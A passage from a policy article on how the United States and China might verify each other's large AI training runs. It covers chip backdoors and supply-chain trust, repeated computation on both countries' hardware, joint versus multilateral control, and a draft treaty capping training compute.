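Scher and Thiergart point out that most security work can ignore hardware backdoors, but a facility shared by rival governments can't. Both sides would need confidence that nobody in the supply chain, which includes Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had tampered with the AI chips. They are unsure what would provide that confidence. They think it might take years of joint work and perhaps new AI chips, and roughly estimate one to six years for a mutually trusted data centre. Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly begin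 immediately, but they know of no public solution to the security problems, so the building would probably be ready long before either side trusted the equipment inside it.

A rigged chip can hardly leak a model from a well-guarded building that sends out only a yes or a no. It could still store secrets for someone to collect later, so no chip should leave the site intact. A chip that reports its location reveals nothing secret, and staff can replace one that stops working. The main remaining danger is that American chips could give a false answer, for example by failing an honest Chinese company or passing a cheating American one.

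Using chips from both countries would help with this. The facility could repeat each calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei machines, as in the plan for separate monitoring devices, and accept only answers that matched. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the network equipment, using one device from the prover, one from the verifier and one from a credible third party, so that any mismatch would alert everyone. As with other added checks, the extra equipment would create more chances of a leak.

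Older chips that both sides could examine would again suit only the simpler jobs, such as comparing answers and controlling the outgoing message. If such a chip were 1,000 times slower than a modern one, the 27-day check would take about 74 years on the same number of chips. Open-source processors are also far slower than the best AI hardware, as Scher and Thiergart note.

Buying chips at random from ordinary stock would protect a small facility better than a large data centre, because a larger purchase is more likely to include an altered chip. If the supplier had altered one chip in every 10,000, a purchase of 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. Harack and colleagues propose that both teams then examine each machine together in a joint workshop, so that neither side is left alone with it.

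Ordinary security may be the quickest solution. Scher and Thiergart think that several layers of security might be enough even with insecure AI chips, if very little information could leave the building and the staff had limited contact with the outside. This approach needs less new technology but more political will, because both governments would have to accept a risk that their engineers could not rule out.

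### Who would run the facility

The simplest arrangement is for the two governments to run the facility together, each with its own inspectors and a veto over what enters and leaves. This resembles the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. Harack and colleagues do not think an international institution is always necessary, though institutions become more useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures. Under joint control, however, no third party can say which government is telling the truth when they disagree.

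Another choice is whether the verifier inspects the data centres itself or relies on the other country's regulator. Verifiers usually prefer to inspect directly because the information is more reliable, while the country being inspected may prefer its own regulator, which can keep its secrets at home. Relying on regulators would work badly here, because the United States would need a Chinese agency to report on a Chinese military project, and vice versa.

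The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 offers a model in which more countries share control. It provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories in 89 countries, including the United States and China. Host countries run most of the stations on their territory. The data goes to a centre in Vienna, which shares the raw data and its analysis with every member. The centre leaves each government to judge whether a test took place.

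The United States and China have signed that treaty but not ratified it, and it is not in force. The monitoring network operates anyway, which suggests that rivals can share equipment and data before they settle everything else. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect, and even then a visit would need 30 votes from a council of 51 states.

An AI facility could not share its raw data so widely, because a training record may contain the model itself, whereas a seismic record reveals little about the country where the station is. The facility could instead give every member the commitments, the list of machines, any tampering alarms and the final results. If the United States then claimed that a Chinese company had failed a check, other countries could see whether the facility had reported a failure. Sharing results would not protect them against a rigged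 chip, because every member would receive the same false result.

### A draft treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Researchers at Cankaya's institute have drafted a treaty that would concentrate control much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until it can be made safe. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval above 10²². The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

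An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would lead a coalition of states. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the data centre for any training run above the lower limit and approve the run in writing. The technical body could also test finished models at its own facilities or at monitored data centres. It would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. Other coalition members would have no equivalent right, whereas the test-ban network serves all its members.

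This arrangement gives China formal equality with the United States, which it would not have if American companies reported to the Commerce Department. But inspections of suspected secret sites would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft leaves both countries free to use their own intelligence services, and a veto would look suspicious. Even so, the test-ban treaty's 30-vote rule is a better safeguard against a powerful state protecting itself.

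The draft is stronger on finding chips. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The technical body would coordinate efforts to track new chips from the factory onwards, including the production of their memory. Factories it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for nuclear sites. A neutral data centre would need a similar system for tracking down chips, because it can test only the records it is given. But tracking a chip's movements would not reveal a backdoor that the factory had built into it.

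The draft also allows for mechanisms that would let the council switch chips off remotely. Since the council acts only by consensus, neither country could legally give the order alone, but the country whose companies built the mechanism might still be able to use it secretly.

On paper, a state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable all its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. Scher and colleagues include this requirement because a country that left with its chips could quickly begin the forbidden work. But a government determined to leave would have little reason to comply, and the other states might have to use sanctions or force. Keeping the chips in a neutral country would be more reliable, because the departing state would already have given up physical control of them.

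### Finding a host

The published texts from the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing name no host or inspector for AI checks. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and launched it a year later. Its announced purpose was cooperation on AI development and governance, not inspecting data centres. Neither government would be likely to accept a verification centre run from the other's territory, whether from Shanghai or Texas.

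Some Chinese scientists support verification. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 statement from a meeting in Venice, in which Chinese and Western figures, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, drew attention to the need for it. This support falls far short of a government offering a site or agreeing to send its models there.

The two governments could first rehearse with a model that anyone can download, such as one of the many that Chinese laboratories publish. Neither would risk revealing a secret, so they could use existing chips in an ordinary building. Their engineers could practise reading each other's code, repeating calculations and destroying drives, and the host could show that it let both teams work. As with the exercise that Britain and Norway held in 2009, a successful rehearsal would reveal little about how the arrangement would work if one side had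 something to hide.
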